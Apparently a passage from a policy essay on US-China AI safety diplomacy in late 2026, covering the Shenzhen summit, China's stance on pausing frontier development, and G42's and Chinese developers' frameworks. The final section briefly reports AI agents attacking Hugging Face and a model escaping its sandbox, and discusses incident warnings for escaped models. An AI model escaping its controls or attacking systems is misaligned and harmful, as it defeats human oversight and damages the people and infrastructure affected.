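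On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to use their next meeting to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the measure.

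Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump, however, rejected global AI regulation during the trip (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The two governments agreed to draw up an action plan for their relations in general (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

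The most specific result became public after the meeting, when Bessent said on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that a human must be involved before any major military operation (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks included this agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The agreement would not restrict a civilian developer that wanted to release a dangerous model.

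Public accounts do not show whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place or whether the two sides exchanged testing methods. Shenzhen produced statements of intent and one unwritten understanding, but no shared capability threshold.

### Refusing a slowdown without refusing tests

China's government responded quite differently to each of the ideas under discussion, although headlines about Beijing's anger could give the impression that it had rejected AI safety.

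| Idea | Chinese position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slow frontier development across the industry | State media rejected it as a way to preserve US dominance |
| Place independent monitors inside companies | The government has not proposed this, and relies on state-backed standards and outside testing |
| Assess AI before release | Generative AI services already need a security assessment before launch |
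| Add safeguards against loss of control | The foreign ministry and Xi both supported them |
| Cooperate across borders | The government supported this, with a leading role for the UN |

No known Chinese rule requires the pre-launch assessments to cover dangerous capabilities. An exchange of methods could narrow that gap, but so far only Bessent has said he expects one.

China's government also does not object to every delay. In 2023, according to Channel NewsAsia, Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the internet regulator finished its rules on generative AI, and launched several major products after the rules took effect that August. The companies were waiting for permission rather than acting on their own test results. The objection in September was thus to a slowdown that American companies designed and that conflicts with China's national policy of spreading AI through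 every industry.

### What G42 and Chinese developers did

G42 is the only Chinese or Gulf signatory of the Seoul Commitments known to have published a framework with a duty to pause. Anthropic's February decision could have undermined that duty, but three months later G42's website still offered the framework and did not mention a new version.

G42's unchanged framework is weak evidence of conviction, because a company that had stopped thinking about its framework would also leave it alone. Suppose the chance of an unchanged document after three months is 90% if G42 has internalized the norm and 70% if it is a strategic mimic. Even odds between the two accounts would then shift only slightly, to 9 to 7 in favor of internalization. A new edition that kept the duty to pause and explained why G42 disagreed with Anthropic would be far more informative.

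No Chinese company is known to have had a published framework to revise, and the companies' domestic pledge did not require them to stop. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights in August, and its employees worked on the November guidance for open models, but neither is known to be a reaction to Anthropic.

The closest Chinese test of how others responded to Anthropic's retreat in February is the framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. Its second version, published five months later, still recommends suspending work on models in the red zone. Internalization and localization both predict this, so the case does not distinguish between them. The recommendation also still applied only to other people's models.

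It is unclear whether G42 or any Chinese developer revised its commitments after the September call or answered it publicly. The replies came from newspapers and ministries, and a foreign ministry spokesman's statements are poor evidence of what engineers at Alibaba or DeepSeek think about testing.

Localization fits the Chinese state's responses that autumn better than strategic mimicry or internalization does. Officials kept their existing emphasis on human control and state supervision, and rejected the proposal that conflicted with their economic plans. Under strategic mimicry, they would have been expected to offer Amodei some praise, or at least to be polite, though mimicry could still explain their softer tone on 15 September, nine days before Xi's talks with Trump. If they had internalized the American norm, they would have shown more interest in when a developer should stop.

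### Power rivalry and escaped agents

Rivalry would explain much of what the two governments did, even if no norm influenced them. A country that is behind has a reason to refuse a freeze, since it would stay behind, while the leading country may fear that a pause would let the other catch up. Both can still support a hotline or human control over military operations, because neither measure requires them to give up a more capable model.

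China may also have cooperated partly to limit American chip controls. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* presents Xi's warmth in Shenzhen as perhaps his best strategy for stopping new restrictions, and quotes an economist who thought China needed to halt the "spiral". The first AI talks took place within trade negotiations, which makes this motive more plausible. If AI safety was mainly a bargaining tool, Chinese interest in the dialogue should fall once the chip dispute is settled or hopeless.

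China is drafting a mandatory safety standard for its own AI agents that could slow Chinese companies as well as foreign ones, so rivalry alone does not explain it. Two recent incidents explain it better. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 reportedly escaped its sandbox in August, so officials in both the United States and China had seen a domestic model get past its controls. These incidents cannot be the only cause, however, because China's policy on agents dates from May.

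The attack on Hugging Face also gave China an argument against the American approach. Hugging Face said it used Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 model to analyse the intrusion after more tightly restricted US models proved less useful. A Chinese official could therefore cite the incident as evidence both that agents need stronger controls and that defenders benefit from open weights, which American safety frameworks tend to treat as a risk.

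Governments can use the incident channel without sharing beliefs about capability thresholds. If a model escapes and attacks a power company abroad, its home government will want to explain quickly that no army ordered the attack, and the other government will want to know whether to believe it. Officials would have to decide which incidents require a warning. A rule requiring a warning whenever a model escaped during testing would bring them closer to the American frameworks, because it would apply even if the model had not yet done any damage.
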